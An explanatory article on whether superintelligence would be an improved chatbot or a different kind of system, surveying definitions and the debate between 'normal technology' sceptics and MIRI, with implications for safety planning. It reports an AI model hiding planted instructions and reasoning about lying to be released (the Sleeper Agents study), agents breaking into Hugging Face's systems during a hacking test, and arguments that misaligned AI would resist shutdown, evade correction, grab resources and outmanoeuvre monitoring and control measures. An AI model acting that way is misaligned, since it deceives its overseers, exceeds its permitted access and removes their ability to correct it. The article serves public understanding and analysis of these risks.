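# Will superintelligence be a better chatbot or a different kind of system? Expert expectations and their effect on safety planning

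## What superintelligence means and where the two expectations differ

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, from physics and engineering to planning and persuasion. Several large AI companies have said they aim to build it. People who work on AI disagree about how much it would resemble today's systems. On the incremental view, it would be a more capable version of the assistants and tools already in use. On the qualitative view, it would be a different kind of system, and experience with today's products would be a poor guide to it. The disagreement matters for safety planning because developers can test their safety methods only on the systems they have, and the results apply to later systems only to the extent that those systems are similar.

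### Basic terms

Today's AI assistants run on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to answer questions and do tasks. The most familiar product built on an LLM is the chatbot, which replies when a person types a message and then does nothing until the person types again.

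An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, without a human directing each step. The same LLM can run both a chatbot and an agent. If a user asks a chatbot why a program keeps crashing, it returns an explanation. An agent given the same request opens the files, changes the code, runs it and reads the new error message, repeating this until the program works or the agent runs out of budget.

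Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that roughly matches human ability across most cognitive tasks, though some writers compare it to a typical adult and others to an expert. Popular accounts, such as the Business Today article *'AI is like fake news'*, tend to rank AGI above single-task systems and below superintelligence.

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. A misaligned chatbot might flatter people when they need correcting, whereas a misaligned agent can act on the wrong aim. The more capable the agent is, the less people can count on noticing in time to stop it.

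### The strict definitions

The idea of superintelligence is older than the word. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", even the cleverest. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good inferred that such a machine could design even better ones, a process he named the "intelligence explosion". He opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. People often quote his claim that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need to make, but leave out his condition that it be docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

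Most researchers now start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of "superintelligence". In a 1997 draft of *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", from creative work in science to wisdom and dealing with other people. He deliberately left open how it would be built, so it might be one computer, a network of them, or cultured brain tissue.

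The words "practically every field" exclude systems that excel at only one task. Chess programs have been able to beat every human player for years, but they don't count as superintelligent because they can only play chess.

More recently, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. In its October 2025 statement, it described superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

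These definitions all cover a broad range of abilities, but they use different standards of comparison. Good compared his machine with any individual man, while Bostrom used the best human brains in each field. "All humans" in the institute's version could mean each human individually or humanity working together, which is a much higher standard. A system might outdo every living physicist and still fall short of what the profession can do collectively.

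All of these definitions also rely on an adverb ("far", "much", "significantly") to describe the size of the gap. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whose work shaped much of the qualitative view, tried to be more precise in *Superintelligent*, an encyclopedia entry last updated in 2016. He called a system "weakly superhuman" in a class of problems if it beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time, and "strongly superhuman" if it beats everyone by a significant margin. On his account, a superintelligence must be strongly superhuman in every cognitive domain, except where perfect play makes that impossible, as in noughts and crosses, which a careful child can already play perfectly. "Significant margin" is still vague, but the scale at least distinguishes a system that is slightly better than experts from one that is much better.

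### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, describes them with page references.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a human brain, running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, since four hours at that speed equal about four and a half years of uninterrupted thought. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. A sceptic can reply that speed may not be enough for every problem, because someone who fails to grasp a theorem in a year will not necessarily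 grasp it in a thousand.

Bostrom's collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across a wide range of fields. Adding members or organising them better improves it. It does best on work that splits into parallel parts, but its members must spend effort communicating. *Superintelligence 5* compares a person working at ten times normal speed, who would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, with ten ordinary people searching side by side, who would find it only a bit sooner than one.

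Quality superintelligence is, almost by definition, the hardest form to picture. Such a system would be at least as fast as a human mind and could do intellectual tasks that humans cannot in practice do at all. Bostrom compares the difference to that between humans and other animals. Chimpanzees would not develop calculus even if they had unlimited time or a million of them worked together.

The three forms differ in what Bostrom called direct reach, meaning the tasks each can do by itself. He thought their indirect reach was the same, since any of them could eventually build the others.

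The forms correspond only roughly to the two expectations. Someone with the incremental view will find the speed and collective forms easy to accept, because they only require running an assistant of roughly human ability faster or running a hundred thousand copies of it. The quality form is closer to what people with the qualitative view have in mind. Yet a system that completes a millennium of work by evening would hardly feel like a familiar assistant to its supervisors, even if a human could have had each of its thoughts. A large enough increase in speed or scale can make supervision methods that worked before fail.

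### Looser uses of the word

Outside this literature, the meaning of "superintelligence" has shifted. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, applied the word to a consumer product in a July 2025 open letter titled *Personal Superintelligence*. He described an assistant that knows its users deeply, understands their goals and helps achieve them, partly through glasses that can see and hear what the wearer sees and hears. He contrasted this with the plans of others in the industry who, he wrote, want to direct superintelligence centrally toward automating all valuable work.

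Zuckerberg's letter is mostly about whom the system would serve. He did not specify how capable it would have to be, and an assistant well short of the best human experts could do much of what he listed. His picture of the product is therefore close to the incremental view. However, he also wrote that Meta had begun to see its systems improve themselves, the kind of observation that alarms people with the qualitative view.

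The loosest use of "superintelligence" now has official standing in the United States. On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country should replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake" (reported by the trade publication MeriTalk in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*). Croxton (2026), *'Super Intelligence'*, published by the military news site Defense One, pointed out the problem with this, describing it as an attempt to rebrand AI "with an existing term of art".

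A week after the speech, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits.

Section 1 of the executive order, whose full text appears in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, argues that current systems have outgrown their old name and "increasingly represent not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". Section 3, however, defines "Super Intelligence" as what section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code already calls "artificial intelligence". That statute, summarised in Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions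 in pursuit of objectives defined by humans, which plausibly includes an ordinary spam filter. In American federal documents written under the order, the term therefore does not indicate how capable a system is.

This may change, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose legislative language for a new definition reflecting the capabilities described in section 1. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What’s In A Name?* (2026), pointed out that only Congress can change the statutory definition, that the order imposes nothing on private parties, and that it leaves open whether the proposal will be made public. According to *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, Trump went further in late November, posting that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange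 Commission would soon make the term mandatory.

After the November 2026 midterm elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, as Landes reported in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. She was presumably still using the term in its strict sense.

### Three questions inside one

Whether superintelligence will be a slightly smarter chatbot or a different kind of system is a bad question, even for people who use the word "superintelligence" strictly, because it combines three questions, and answering one doesn't answer the others.

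One question is how far a superintelligent system's ability would exceed that of humans. It could be only slightly better than the best human experts, who could still follow its reasoning and catch many of its mistakes. Or it could be so far ahead that they couldn't judge its work even if it were explained to them. Yudkowsky's distinction between weakly and strongly superhuman systems concerns the size of this gap, and Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence are different ways it could open.

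None of the strict definitions mentions goals, so they leave open whether the system is a tool or an agent. A tool does what a person asks and stops, while an agent keeps working towards a goal and chooses its own intermediate steps. *Superintelligence 5* similarly notes that Bostrom's chapter covers the ways intelligence can be better, but that superintelligent systems might also vary in other respects, such as whether they are goal-directed or merely reflexive.

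Expectations also differ about how superintelligence will arrive. If progress is continuous, capabilities grow without large sudden jumps, so each system resembles the one before and developers can learn as they go. If the arrival is sudden, the intermediate systems never exist or exist too briefly to study. Two people could agree on every property of the final system and still disagree about whether there will be time to prepare for it. Bostrom gave the speed of the transition its own chapter, which the reading group's next instalment, *Superintelligence 6*, discusses separately from the forms of superintelligence.

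In ordinary talk, people bundle the answers to these three questions together. "A slightly smarter chatbot" suggests a small gap, a tool and a gradual arrival, while "a different kind of system" suggests a vast gap, an agent and a sudden arrival. If each question had only two answers, there would be eight combinations, and these phrases cover only two.

One of the neglected six is easy to illustrate with a hypothetical company that sells a question-answering service. Its model answers each question and then stops. It has no tools, no memory between questions and no task of its own. The company tests each version on the same set of very hard problems from every field, on which the best specialists fail half the time. The first version also fails half the time. The company releases a new version every six months, and each fails on a quarter fewer problems than the one before.

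The second version fails on 37.5% of the problems and the third on about 28%. Customers notice steady improvement but no dramatic jump. After ten years and twenty updates, the failure rate is 0.5 × 0.75²⁰, or about 0.16% (roughly one problem in 630), while the specialists, if they have not improved, still fail on half.

If the test problems fairly represent cognitive work, that service is superintelligent by both Good's definition and Bostrom's. Its ability is extreme, but it is ordinary in the other two respects, since it remains a tool and arrived by small steps. People who predicted "just a better chatbot" and people who predicted a mind far beyond any human's could both claim to have been right. Its users would still have a difficulty, because when the service and the world's leading specialist disagree, the service is nearly always right, and the specialist has no independent way to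 identify the rare case where it is wrong.

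## The view that superintelligence would be an improved version of today's tools

The best-developed case for the incremental view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025 by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, a professor and a doctoral student in computer science at Princeton University. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, and they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They expect it to bring profound changes, spread over decades. They don't believe in superintelligence itself, which they described in a guide to the essay that September as incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

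Other people arrive at similar-sounding forecasts from different premises. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks superintelligence is possible and close, but expects smooth progress towards it. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, expects LLMs to become more useful but thinks that making them larger will never produce superintelligence. Commentators often treat these positions as one, although the same evidence affects them differently. A technical breakthrough next month would count against Newport's view and support Altman's. By their own account, it should make no difference to Narayanan and Kapoor, who predict slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly.

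The AI Futures Project published the most detailed reply to the essay, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a few months later. This Californian research group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents soon outperform humans at almost every task.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor divide intelligence into capability, which is roughly how well a system performs tasks, and power, which is the ability to change one's environment. They argue that power is what matters for AI's effects on the world. In their view, humans owe their power more to tools and institutions than to biology, and AI is another tool. A fair comparison is therefore between an AI system and people who also have AI, and progress in AI improves both.

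A company could buy an extremely capable system and still decide what it may spend and whose approval it needs. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a former IBM executive, quotes the essay's description of the resulting division of labour, in which people and organisations keep control and directing AI takes up a growing share of human work.

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel also defended the distinction between intelligence and power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) argued that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains leads to the absurd conclusion that Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

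The distinction between capability and power is sound, but it doesn't settle who ends up with power, because capability helps people acquire it. Stalin was not born with power but gained it partly through his abilities, and a capable enough agent might do the same. The AI Futures Project was unsure how much the distinction mattered, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that dangerously capable systems are worth discussing. The group argued that even if AI never surpassed the brightest humans, society would still face minds of that standard that ran many times faster and could be copied at will, which are Bostrom's speed and collective forms of superintelligence.

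Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control advanced AI without first aligning it, and that this doesn't look especially hard. Operators can audit a system before use, monitor it while it runs and give it only the access it needs for the job. The AI Futures Project agreed that such measures are valuable while AI is close to human level. For anything much more capable, it compared them to ordinary computer security, which works against common criminals but not against a determined national intelligence service. Spy agencies also have good computer security, but they still have to worry about whether their own staff are working for the enemy. The two sides disagree about control largely because they disagree about how capable AI will become.

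Narayanan and Kapoor hold that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. This claim became harder to defend in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* called the experiments reckless and blamed OpenAI's haste to make progress on the test. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that letting an agent reach the outside world is a form of deployment, and that OpenAI applied ordinary controls badly. But deployment would then begin inside the laboratory, before the hospitals, courts and regulators they rely on have had any chance to slow it down.

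### The slow spread of technology through institutions

Much of the essay's case for gradual change concerns what happens after a capability exists. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, prepared for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divided the process into four stages. Researchers develop a method, companies build products with it, early users learn what the products are good for, and then organisations and laws adapt. For example, LLMs are a method, an AI code editor is a product, and individuals who build simple apps with the editor are early adopters. Each stage limits how fast change can happen, and a better model doesn't remove the limits at later stages. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious disadvantages of not modernising it.

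Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier examined about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. Safety was a major reason, because a complicated model can do well in testing and then fail in use. They cite a sepsis-detection tool, sold by the health-records company Epic, that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

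They also distinguish deployment, which makes a capability available, from diffusion, which is how many people use it and for what. A company can deploy a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but few of them may use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

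The AI Futures Project objected that Narayanan and Kapoor had studied the most cautious adopters, although the most aggressive ones determine the pace. It cited one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Many of them had not waited for their institutions' approval. The group also doubted that hours of use measure importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon.

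The medical figures look contradictory. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor cited an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Most of the AI use in the survey was for simpler tasks, such as transcribing dictated notes. "Using AI for clinical decisions" can mean anything from checking a drug interaction to letting AI make the diagnosis, so neither number measures how much medical practice has changed.

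Evidence about employment favours Narayanan and Kapoor so far. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) reported that the Mayo Clinic used more than 250 AI models but was employing more radiologists. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, found that radiology jobs were still increasing. He also cited the AI researcher François Chollet's observation that AI was not yet doing any job from start to finish.

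The AI Futures Project's main scenario doesn't require widespread adoption, only adoption by the AI laboratories, the government and the military. Laboratories are lightly regulated, know how to use their own models and can apply a new one to AI research immediately. The group argued that if this research produced superintelligence, the laboratories could use it to overcome the remaining obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape.

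Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because every round of real-world testing had to be safe, whereas the game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It argues that self-driving cars took so long because they needed far more data than a person does, and that later systems may need less. This argument works well for driving but less well for a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years, because a quicker learner must still wait for the results. Narayanan and Kapoor concede, in a footnote to their guide, that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence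 explosion.

Some critics accept that AI's effects may be gradual but reject the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, argues that impacts could arrive gradually at first without AI being much like earlier technologies. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* discusses an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives deferring to AI "oracles" on most big company decisions. "Normal" is a strange word for such an oracle, which would be much like the hypothetical question-answering service described earlier.

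### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Popular accounts of superintelligence often place mice, chimpanzees and humans along a line, with future AI far to the right. Narayanan and Kapoor object that intelligence is poorly defined, especially across species, and can't be measured along one dimension. They expect few real-world tasks to be like chess, where machines far outperform people, and they do not expect forecasting or persuasion to be among those few.

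Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, made a related argument in the summer of 2026. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, they wrote that humans and machines are not advancing along the same scale. AI greatly exceeds people at some tasks but is hopeless at others that any child can do. Because it talks as people do, users imagine that its mind is catching up with theirs. Riemer and Peter called this "anthropomorphic seduction" and thought it had distorted reactions to the Hugging Face attack, which they considered a security failure at OpenAI rather than a sign that a machine was awakening.

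The AI Futures Project answered by citing *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a 2017 joke paper in which Garfinkel and colleagues used the same style of reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. Size has no single scale either. A snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person by one measure and smaller by another, but we can say that a jumbo jet is larger than a person without settling the case of the snake. Similarly, the project wrote, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew.

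The reply works against the charge of incoherence, because Bostrom's definition doesn't need a single scale. It compares a system with the best humans field by field, and a system that outperforms them in every field comes out ahead however the fields are weighted. The objection is stronger against the looser habit of seeing a model excel at one kind of test and assuming that everything else has improved to match. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns against that inference and its reverse. It argues that even a system of outstanding general intelligence might sometimes fail at obvious tasks, so a silly mistake by itself is little evidence that a system lacks general intelligence.

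AI systems have also improved quickly at some tasks they used to fail. Humans can solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best AI score that spring was about 0.5%. By September the best score had risen to 62.7% under standard conditions, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A failure on a simple task may therefore be out of date by the time someone cites it as a lasting limit. The improvement doesn't refute Riemer and Peter's broader claim, because a system can close one gap and still be much better at some tasks than others.

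In 2026 the economics writer Noah Smith drew the opposite conclusion from the same unevenness, arguing that today's systems are already superintelligent. A chess example from the psychologist Tom Stafford shows both the appeal of this argument and its limits. Stafford wrote in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, while the best programs exceed 3600. Under the standard rating formula, a gap of 718 points would give Carlsen at his peak an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(718/400)), or about 1.6%, which is equivalent to roughly three draws and no wins in a hundred games. Yet chess has boomed, and people still prefer to watch other people play it.

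Smith argues that superintelligence has already arrived, which would mean it looks a lot like a chatbot. His argument relaxes the requirement that a system excel in practically every field, so it is a claim about what "superintelligence" should mean. It offers little reassurance about a system that did meet the strict definition.

### Gradual progress towards superintelligence

Altman set out his version of the incremental view in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. The Week defines the singularity as the point at which people can no longer keep up with the speed at which AI improves itself. Altman wrote that the take-off had already started and that people were finding it less strange than they might have expected. He wrote that they soon take each new ability for granted and ask for the next. He described exponential progress as one smooth curve that looks vertical when facing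 forwards and flat when looking back. By August 2026, according to The Week, he believed that the singularity had arrived.

The AI Futures Project doesn't dispute that progress will be smooth. Its own forecasts contain curves that become very steep, but no sudden jumps. It compared them to Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is barely higher than the one a millimetre away. A quantity that doubles every year and one that doubles every month both grow smoothly, but after a year the first is twice its original size and the second is 4,096 times. Developers can therefore infer very little from Altman's smooth curve about how long they would have to study each system before the next one appeared.

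In the same essay, Altman wrote that speeding up AI research may be AI's most significant use. The AI Futures Project quotes that line as evidence that some laboratories are openly working towards an intelligence explosion. So the two sides expect a similar process and disagree mainly about whether people will be able to cope with it.

Others doubt that the process has got as far as Altman thinks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom The Week also quotes, complained that none of the executives announcing the singularity had defined it. He added that people could still switch the systems off. He also said that employers who had boasted of replacing staff with AI were quietly rehiring.

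### The limits of language models

Newport makes a narrower claim than Narayanan and Kapoor, and doesn't call superintelligence incoherent. He wrote in 2026 that nobody knows how to build it or whether it is possible, and that if it is possible, it is many technical innovations away. In his view, making LLMs larger and training them more would not be nearly enough. He dismissed the idea that the models will find the missing innovations themselves as a way of avoiding the technical details.

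In an earlier post, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport imagined a speaker at a bioethics conference explaining how to fence in a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would first want to know why anyone expected to clone one. One reader, who described himself as a safety researcher sceptical of LLMs, replied that a talk about fences would be quite reasonable if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus and some founders of the field thought it might kill everyone.

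Newport supported his case in that post by saying that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond basic demonstrations. This was one of his few claims that could be tested quickly, and it has not held up. In his 2026 essay, he described LLM agents as a fairly common technology that millions of software developers use every day with minimal trouble.

His main claim is harder to test because he doesn't name the innovations he thinks are missing. In remarks quoted by The Week, Bostrom suggested that one is the ability to keep learning from experience. Current systems lack it, so using them is like working with a brilliant, highly educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". A laboratory might solve this problem next year, or it might take decades.

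If LLMs stall, that would count against only one method of building AI. Newport points out that many of the most impressive AI systems, including those used to play games, study proteins and drive cars, have little to do with LLMs. The sceptical researcher agreed with him that LLMs are not the route to superintelligence, but still put the chance of it arriving within twenty years at about 50%.

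## The view that superintelligence would be a mind far beyond human ability

On the qualitative view, a superintelligence would compare to humans roughly as humans compare to other animals. In the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom pointed out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, because humans have a modest advantage in general intelligence. Humanity's fate could similarly depend on a machine with such an advantage over humans. Humans get to build the machine, but Bostrom thought they would probably get only one chance, since an unfriendly superintelligence would stop anyone from replacing it or changing its preferences.

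The starkest recent version is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. Their colleagues set out the case more briefly in *The Problem*, an essay MIRI released earlier that year. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

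Proponents of this view argue that human ability covers only a small part of the possible range, and that machines can surpass it because they are fast and easy to copy and enlarge. They expect that training a machine to succeed at long tasks will make it pursue goals, and that a capable enough machine with the wrong goal will defeat humans in ways humans cannot foresee.

### The scale of intelligence

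*My Childhood Role Model* (2008) describes two scales of intelligence that Yudkowsky drew in his lectures. The everyday version is a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. In his own version, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end, and the line continues far to the right. He puts the village idiot and Einstein next to each other because their brains have the same parts and differ at most by minor genetic tweaks.

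The gap between average human intelligence and Einstein's affects how much warning people would get before AI surpassed both. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction loosely based on Bostrom's book, gives an example with invented scores in which AI gains two points a year. If an average person scores 100 and Einstein 200, AI takes fifty years to close the gap, and people can spend those decades testing it and building institutions around it. If the average person scores 98 and Einstein 100, it takes one year. The village idiot scores 90 on this second scale, so five years after reaching Einstein's level, AI is as far above Einstein as Einstein is above the village idiot.

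The FAQ defends the compressed scale by pointing to evolution, which took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees but only about five million to get from there to humans. The gap between an average person and Einstein came from ordinary variation, with no further evolution. Bostrom drew a similar lesson, calling humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". Humans filled that niche because they reached it first, which is no reason to think they are near the top of the scale.

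The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's drawing at a 2006 conference and said that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless, and attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap because he had read about planet-sized brains at twelve. He admitted that generalising from fiction is a fallacy.

Hofstadter had a point, because similarity in brain design is a poor measure of similarity in ability. Mice have a hippocampus and a cerebellum too, and no village idiot could have written Einstein's 1905 papers. But this also supports Yudkowsky's argument, because if minor changes to one design produce differences that large, there is little reason to expect ability to stop just above Einstein's. The drawing is a good argument against a ceiling at human level, but it can't show how far beyond that level ability can go or how fast a machine would improve.

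The argument also does not depend on AI improving at every skill at the same rate. MIRI expects weak systems to have a strange mixture of subhuman and superhuman skills, and strong ones to fall well outside the human range. By the time a system matches people at its weakest skill, it may be far better than them at everything else. Uneven progress, which sceptics cite against superintelligence, could therefore mean that AI is never "human-level" in any ordinary sense.

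### Speed, copies and goals

Some advantages of machines don't depend on new insight into intelligence. MIRI notes that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Evolution had trouble enlarging the human brain because bigger heads need a wider birth canal, which makes walking harder, whereas a company can sometimes enlarge an AI system just by connecting more chips. Developers can also copy and edit a digital system, and *Superintelligence 5* adds that some kinds of AI could share memories.

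MIRI suggests picturing superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, one of the speeds Bostrom imagined for a brain emulation. MIRI concedes that technology would not advance ten thousand times faster, because experiments would still take time.

MIRI expects a system like that to be an agent rather than a tool, because finishing long, difficult tasks in a surprising world requires skill at getting around obstacles and a disposition to keep going. A system with both is pursuing a goal, whether or not it has anything like human desires. The chess program Stockfish already does this within chess. It never eases off against a weak opponent, and when the opponent blocks its plan, it immediately finds another. People often remark that ChatGPT doesn't seem to pursue any goal, and also that it is bad at long projects.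 MIRI thinks these observations are connected, and that training a system to finish long projects will also make it more goal-directed.

The developers would then need to give it the right goal, and MIRI doubts that they can. Engineers adjust a neural network until its behaviour scores well. They don't write its goals directly, and a network can behave well for many different reasons. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Similarly, training an AI not to harm people wouldn't necessarily make it care about them.

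A system with an unintended goal would have reason to resist shutdown, avoid correction and acquire resources, because almost any goal is easier to achieve that way. Researchers call this thesis instrumental convergence.

Nobody can predict exactly how such a system would win. A beginner playing Stockfish can be confident of losing without being able to predict its moves, and MIRI expects humanity to be in the same position once AI can "play" the whole world. The FAQ compares this position to that of lions, which are stronger and faster than people but live in zoos because humans are playing a game that lions can't comprehend.

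MIRI also warns against treating uncertainty about a system's goals as a reason for optimism. A lottery ticket either wins or loses, but its chance of winning isn't 50%, and MIRI thinks most possible goals are losing tickets. But training doesn't select goals at random the way a lottery selects winners, and MIRI accepts that deep learning is much less random than natural selection. Its estimate of over 90% therefore depends heavily on how badly training misses its target, and the story about sugar and fat is only suggestive evidence about that.

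### Chatbots as a stage on the way

This argument does not depend on chatbots. In *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Soares and Yudkowsky answer that their worry is about later systems. Yudkowsky has worked on the problem since 2001 and Soares since 2013, before ChatGPT existed. They think the large AI companies are trying to build superintelligence and that chatbots are "a pit stop along the way". ChatGPT's popularity matters to them mainly because it has made the public willing to discuss where the research is heading.

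Bostrom likewise wrote in 2014 that he was not arguing that a big breakthrough was near. This makes the qualitative view hard to refute by pointing out what LLMs can't do. If Newport is right that LLMs will never become superintelligent, Soares and Yudkowsky could still say that some other method will eventually produce superintelligence. The drawback is that very little that happens in the next few years could count as evidence against their view.

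People who hold this view do take some evidence from current systems. MIRI cites *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave a model secret instructions during training. The model hid them during evaluations and reasoned, not very competently, about when to lie so that the company would release it. MIRI worries that people see such clumsy deception and conclude that deception by AI is harmless. However, because the researchers planted the instructions, the experiment shows that concealment is possible but doesn't show that ordinary training produces it.

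In *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, Soares and Yudkowsky say nobody knows whether large obstacles remain. Small adjustments to current methods might be enough, or the field might need another insight as important as those behind its past breakthroughs. They cite earlier limits that AI overcame. Computers struggled for decades to tell a cat from a car, until the neural network AlexNet made a dramatic advance in 2012. Go programs lagged far behind chess programs until AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Language models could barely talk coherently in 2019. When Soares and Yudkowsky were writing in July 2025, models still struggled with the video game Pokémon, but they advised sceptics not to take much comfort from that.

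This record is a weak guide to timing, since a list of obstacles researchers have overcome leaves out the ones that remain. Soares and Yudkowsky acknowledge that superintelligence might be a decade or more away, but they think the danger justifies an aggressive international response.

### Quantitatively and qualitatively superhuman

Leopold Aschenbrenner, an AI investor and former OpenAI employee, came to a similar view by extrapolating from current trends. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he described two ways he expected AI systems to surpass people by the end of the decade.

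Aschenbrenner expected superintelligent systems to be quantitatively superhuman because billions of them would think orders of magnitude faster than people. They could read every scientific paper ever written, and each copy could learn from the experience of all the others. This combines Bostrom's speed and collective forms of superintelligence. Aschenbrenner thought they would also be qualitatively superhuman, which he considered more important but harder to imagine. They would write code too complicated for any human to understand, even if the systems spent decades trying to explain it. Problems that would hold up human scientists for decades would seem obvious to them.

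His example from an existing system is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which no human expert had expected. He thinks a superintelligence would produce moves like that in many fields.

Move 37 is good evidence that training can produce strategies people wouldn't have thought of. It is weaker evidence for strategies they could never understand, because professional players studied the move afterwards and could see why it was strong. Aschenbrenner's comparisons also leave open whether people could eventually understand a superintelligence. He wrote that it might exceed adults as adults exceed primary-school children, and that humans would be like teenagers stuck on Newtonian physics while it explored quantum mechanics. Children grow up, and some of those teenagers will learn quantum mechanics in a few years, whereas the chimpanzees in Bostrom's comparison will never learn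 calculus.

The difference matters for supervision because teenagers could check at least some steps of a slow explanation, while chimpanzees could check none. Aschenbrenner's claim about inexplicable code fits the chimpanzee comparison, but his school comparisons don't. He acknowledged that the error bars on all this are "extremely large".

His route to superintelligence also differs from MIRI's in emphasis. He expected AI to take over AI research and compress a decade of progress into a year or less, but he thought the jump would be "wild enough" even at the existing pace of progress.

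### How long AI would stay near human level

*The Problem* drew some of its sharpest criticism from people who also fear an AI takeover. The dispute began over its claim that AI far surpasses every human at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. MIRI's best example is AlphaGo Zero, which took three days to go from knowing nothing about Go to beating every human.

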